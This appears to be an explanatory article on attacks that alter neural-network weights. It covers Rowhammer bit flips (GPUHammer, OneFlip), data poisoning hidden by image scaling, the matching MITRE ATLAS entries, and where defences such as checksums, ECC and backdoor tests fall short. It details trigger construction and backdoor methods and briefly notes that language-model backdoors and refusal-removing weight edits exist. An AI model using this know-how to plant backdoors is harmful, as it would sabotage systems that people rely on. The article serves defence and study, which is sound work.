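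The targets were five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit weights. In that format, flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, which would turn 0.75 into 49,152. Two of the four bits tested were in this position. Flipping one cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, and flipping the other cut it to 0.02%. No model scored above 0.12% after either flip, and random guessing among 1,000 categories would score 0.1%. Flipping the other two bits, which were in the mantissa, never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

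These are the worst results from 50 attempts with each bit, but eight attempts with one of the harmful bits were enough for the models to lose more than 99% of their accuracy on average.

The attack had clear limits in 2025. None of the eight bits was in the position of the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, although Lin and colleagues thought a longer search would probably find one that was. They produced no flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and a laptop RTX 3080. The attack also suits sabotage better than covert manipulation, because users soon notice a classifier that is almost always wrong.

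### OneFlip: a backdoor in one weight

A smaller change to a weight can leave a model working normally until the attacker wants it to fail. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduced OneFlip, an attack that flips a single bit to create a backdoor, which a trigger in the input then activates.

The attack targets the model's last layer, which computes a score for each class by multiplying feature values by weights and adding the results. Suppose one feature is usually 0.1 and its weight for the class "90 km/h speed limit" is 0.75, so it adds 0.075 to that class's score. If the attacker flips the lowest exponent bit of the weight, the weight becomes 1.5 and the feature adds 0.15, which rarely changes the model's answer. The attacker then submits a picture with a trigger that raises the feature to 10. The feature now adds 15, which is usually enough for that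 class to win. It adds less to the other classes' scores because most weights lie between −1 and 1.

Flipping the highest exponent bit would not work here, because it would ruin the model for ordinary pictures too. In the researchers' tests, raising a last-layer weight to just 40 often did noticeable damage. Flipping one of the lower exponent bits keeps the weight below 2, so the trigger has to supply the rest of the effect.

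To add the trigger to a picture x, the attacker computes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

where Δ is a pattern of colours and m is a mask that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The attacker finds both by gradient descent, with the model's weights held fixed, so that the chosen feature becomes large while the mask stays faint. This is much the same calculation as for a classical adversarial example. OneFlip therefore combines the two meanings of "attack on the weights": the attacker exploits the existing weights to compute the trigger and alters one of them to make it work.

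Li and colleagues tested four main combinations of data and model. Success means that the model assigned a picture to the attacker's chosen class.

| Pictures and model | Accuracy lost on ordinary pictures | Success with flip and trigger | Success with trigger only | Success with flip only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.01 points | 99.96% | 14.26% | 10.24% |
| German traffic signs, VGG-16 | 0.16 points | 99.35% | 4.57% | 3.27% |
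| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 0.05 points | 99.93% | 1.36% | 1.27% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 0.003 points | 99.33% | 0.65% | 0.11% |

The flip has almost no effect without the trigger, which itself has little effect alone. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a model would assign about 10% of the pictures to the chosen class even without an attack.

The researchers also compared OneFlip with a classical adversarial attack that computes one pattern to push every picture towards a chosen class. Each attack used 1,024 sample pictures. The adversarial pattern succeeded between 28.5% and 56.3% of the time, depending on the model, while OneFlip succeeded more than 99% of the time. The comparison shows how much one altered weight helps an attacker who wants to reuse the same pattern. It does not show that weight tampering is generally more effective than adversarial examples, because an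 attacker who can compute a new change for each picture does not need a reusable pattern.

OneFlip needs far more access than an ordinary adversarial attack. *What Are the Prerequisites?*, a page on the project's website, lists four conditions: the attacker must run a program on the computer that hosts the model, that computer must have vulnerable memory, the attacker must know the model's structure and weights, and they must be able to submit pictures with the trigger. Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low, because many companies keep their models secret and attackers may find it hard to get onto the same machine. The first reason doesn't apply to companies that run publicly available models.

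A related attack targets quantised models, which save memory by storing weights as small integers. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, Luo and Zeng, 2025) reports an average success rate of 98.9%, also with a single flipped bit.

### What real memory allows

Only some memory cells can flip, and each tends to flip in one direction. On their two test machines, Li and colleagues found 22,918 such cells, of which 11,660 changed from 0 to 1, the direction OneFlip needs. One of these cells also has to hold the right bit of a suitable weight. The attacker has some choice of weights, since 789 of the 5,120 last-layer weights in the CIFAR-10 model and 57,574 of the 768,000 in the ImageNet model had the right bit pattern. Not all of these would make a good backdoor, however.

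*ROBBIN* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for choosing which bits to flip before considering the hardware. It credits OneFlip with partly accounting for hardware limits by reducing the flips to one. But hammering can also flip bits the attacker did not plan for, which can weaken the backdoor or lower the model's accuracy. Memory chips also vary so much that a backdoor designed for one may fail on another.

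*BridgeHammer* (2026) reverses the order. The attacker first maps the bit flips that a particular chip allows, then designs the backdoor around them, so flips that would have been unwanted side effects become part of the attack. This makes the attack more practical on that chip, but the attacker has to study the victim's hardware in advance.

A memory fault can also disable a model without changing its weights. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* describes FrameFlip, which flips one bit in library code that frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow share. The fault damages the results of any model that uses that code. In the notation, θ stays the same and f changes, so this is not weight tampering, even though it also uses Rowhammer.

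### Changing the weights through training

Training adjusts the weights to fit a set of examples, so an attacker who can change the examples can influence the weights. This is called data poisoning. It can lower a model's overall accuracy, cause particular errors or create a backdoor.

In a common form of backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a small pattern to some training pictures and changes their labels to a class of their choice. The model learns from the unaltered pictures as usual but also learns to associate the pattern with that class. After training, the pattern works as a trigger on other pictures. The process can be written as

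θ′ = Train((p(x₁), y₁), …, (p(xₙ), yₙ)),

where y₁ to yₙ are the labels and the attacker has altered some of the pictures, some of the labels or both. The attacker never has to see or write a single weight.

A person who checks the data may notice this method's pattern, so Quiring and Rieck hid it with image scaling. They considered two situations. In one, a company pays the attacker to train a model, and the attacker needs to hide the pattern only in pictures submitted to the model later. In the other, the attacker is an insider who can change the training pictures but doesn't control the training, and so has to hide the pattern in those pictures.

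The experiments used 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for training and a small network that takes 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Because CIFAR-10 pictures are already that size, the researchers enlarged them to 256 by 256 so that the software would have to shrink them. The trigger was a black square in the lower-left corner. The researchers repeated the test with each of the ten classes as the target and averaged the results.

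When 5% of the training data carried the trigger, the backdoor worked almost every time, and accuracy on unaltered pictures barely changed. Hiding the black square did not reduce the success rate, whether the researchers hid it in the training pictures or only in the later ones. The square was well hidden, but its strong contrast left some unusual noise in that corner.

They also tested clean-label poisoning, in which every training picture keeps its correct label. The attacker picks one photograph, such as a particular dog, and blends it faintly into many pictures of cats:

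X′ = 0.3 · Z + 0.7 · X,

where Z is the dog and X is a cat. Because all these pictures have the label "cat", the model learns to associate that dog with cats, and later labels the unaltered photograph of the dog "cat". This variant needs no trigger when the model is in use. Image scaling hid the blended dog even from close inspection, because it spread a weak change over the whole picture, and lowered the success rate only slightly.

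The two detection methods tested, which Xiao and colleagues had proposed, could not reliably find the hidden squares, because the squares covered too little of the picture. They did better on the blended pictures, where the histogram method caught 94.5% of the attacks and the method based on pixel positions caught 48.2%, at thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pictures. Both rates fell considerably when the attacker matched the histograms.

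Quiring and Rieck say their backdoor needed a fairly large share of the data because it was simple. They did not test defences designed to detect poisoning rather than image scaling, and their small, artificially enlarged pictures differ from a typical collection of large photographs. The study shows that scaling can hide poisoned data, but its 5% figure is a poor guide to how much data an attacker would have to alter in another system.

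This attack enters through the preprocessing p and takes effect in the weights θ, and a report on such an incident should record both. Replacing the resizer before training would prevent the hidden square from reaching the model. After training, the backdoor is in the weights, so replacing the resizer would not remove it. The attacker could no longer hide the trigger in new pictures by the same method, but a visible black square would still activate the backdoor.

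### ATLAS entries for each step

MITRE divides a backdoor attack among several entries, according to what the attacker does at each step.

| Step | ATLAS entry |
|---|---|
| Alter pictures or labels that a model will learn from | Training Data Poisoning (T0020) |
| Change the model's weights, directly or through training | Poison AI Model (T0018.000) |
| Offer a poisoned model to other people | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (T0115.001) |
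| Add the trigger to an input | Craft Adversarial Data: Insert Backdoor Trigger (T0043.004) |
| Use that input to get a wrong classification | Evade AI Model (T0015) |

Not every attack includes all these steps. An insider who poisons a company's data doesn't need to publish a model, and clean-label poisoning works without a trigger. The scaling-based backdoor falls under T0020 for how it gets in and T0018.000 for its effect, but neither category shows that the resizer revealed the hidden pattern.

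T0018.000 covers both routes to changed weights, because MITRE's description includes direct manipulation, poisoned data and further training. The description also includes a general loss of performance, so both GPUHammer and OneFlip fit. Neither T0018.000 nor its parent entry, Manipulate AI Model (T0018), mentions memory faults, and the attacks fit the parent less exactly. MITRE defines T0018 as manipulating a model "artifact" or its bundled components, which suggests a file, but a bit flip can change the copy in memory and leave the file intact.

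In T0043.004, MITRE classifies part of a weight attack under "Craft Adversarial Data". A picture with a trigger is a modified input that causes a wrong classification, so it meets MITRE's definition of adversarial data. But it works reliably only because someone has already changed the weights. An analyst who records only T0043.004 would describe the picture and miss the poisoned model, which will also misclassify the next picture with the same trigger.

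If someone poisons a language model so that a certain phrase activates a backdoor, T0020 and T0018.000 cover the poisoning. T0043.004 applies only to predictive AI, so the closest entry for preparing the phrase is probably LLM Prompt Crafting (T0065).

MITRE also mentions changed weights under LLM Jailbreak (T0054). People with a copy of an open model can train it further or edit its weights so it stops refusing harmful requests. This usually changes only their own copy, so it does not affect other users of the model unless they publish the result.

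### How long the effect lasts

A crafted input affects only the runs that process it. The same file can do harm more than once, for example if many people ask an assistant to summarise a document with hidden text.

Every later run of the affected copy of a model uses the altered weights. After an attack like GPUHammer, all users of that copy get bad answers, even for ordinary pictures. After OneFlip, users almost always get the usual answers, because only inputs with the trigger activate the backdoor.

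How long the change lasts depends on where the altered weights are stored. A bit flip in memory disappears when the operator reloads an intact file from disk, although the attacker may be able to repeat it. Li and colleagues confirmed that the same memory cells stayed vulnerable after the computers restarted. A flip near the end of training can end up in the saved model, and reloading that model does not remove it.

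Poisoned training has the most far-reaching effects because the backdoor is in the weight file and therefore in every copy of it. Deleting the poisoned pictures after training does not change the weights. The developer has to repair or retrain the model and replace every copy in use.

### Why each defence has gaps

Checksums and digital signatures do not protect against poisoned training, because the developer computes the checksum or signs the weight file after the backdoor is in the weights. The check then confirms that the user has an exact copy of the poisoned model.

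A checksum of the weight file on disk also doesn't detect a bit flip in memory. When a server starts, it copies the weights from disk into memory and runs the model from that copy. Rowhammer changes only the copy, so the file's checksum still matches even though the running model has different weights.

The operator can compute a checksum from the weights in memory instead. This would catch a flip like OneFlip's, but only at the next check, and the attacker may have used the backdoor by then. Li and colleagues point out that frequent checks use processor time and memory bandwidth. A check limited to the weights would also miss FrameFlip, because its fault is in the code.

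Memory with error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that let the hardware repair small errors. In the GPUHammer tests, turning on ECC would have corrected the single bit flips the attack relied on. ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. Lin and colleagues considered this overhead reasonable, and NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main protection.

Later work weakened that advice. With ECC off, the attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards, including the A6000, compared with about 16 for the original attack. The ECC on these cards is thought to protect data in blocks of 16 bytes. It can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but three can pass unnoticed or lead to a false correction. Across the four cards, the researchers found 387 double flips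 and two triple flips within such blocks.

With ECC turned on, the attack crashed the A6000 about once an hour on average. It also allowed a program without special privileges to take control of the host computer. The attack targeted the tables that control access to memory, not a model's weights. A precise, silent change to a chosen weight would still be very difficult with ECC on, because triple flips were so rare. But an attacker who controls the computer can change a weight without Rowhammer by writing the new value in the normal way, and ECC will then protect that value like any other.

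The GPUThor researchers saw no bit flips on the GPUs they tested with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in many data-centre cards, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. They recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts how often a program activates each row. Operators can also avoid sharing a GPU with strangers. GPUHammer's attack between users requires the attacker's and victim's data to be in the same memory bank, and according to the paper, NVIDIA's option for dividing a GPU's memory among users prevents this. ECC and separate memory do not protect against poisoned training, because the memory then holds exactly the weights that the training produced.

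Backdoor tests examine the model's behaviour instead of its bits. An accuracy test on ordinary pictures would expose GPUHammer immediately, but OneFlip lowered accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points on average. Neural Cleanse, a more specialised test, searches for a pattern for each class that makes the model assign pictures to that class, then flags classes whose pattern is unusually small. Such tests can find backdoors introduced during training, but developers normally run them before deployment, and a bit can flip afterwards. Li and colleagues claim that OneFlip resists these tests because of this timing. This does not prove that an altered model would pass a test while it was running.

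Retraining makes a planned bit flip less reliable because it changes the weights. After up to five further rounds of training, the average success rate of the OneFlip attack across all candidate combinations fell to about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, even when the attacker also tried neighbouring bits. The best combination still worked about 99% of the time, but an attacker who cannot see the new weights would have to find it by trial and error, so retraining gives the operator some protection.

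A reviewer looking for poisoned data should check the pictures after preprocessing as well as before. The black square that Quiring and Rieck hid in the large pictures is plain to see in the scaled-down ones, and the network learns only from those. Clean-label poisoning is harder to find this way, because the dog blended into the cat picture is faint even after scaling and the label "cat" is correct.
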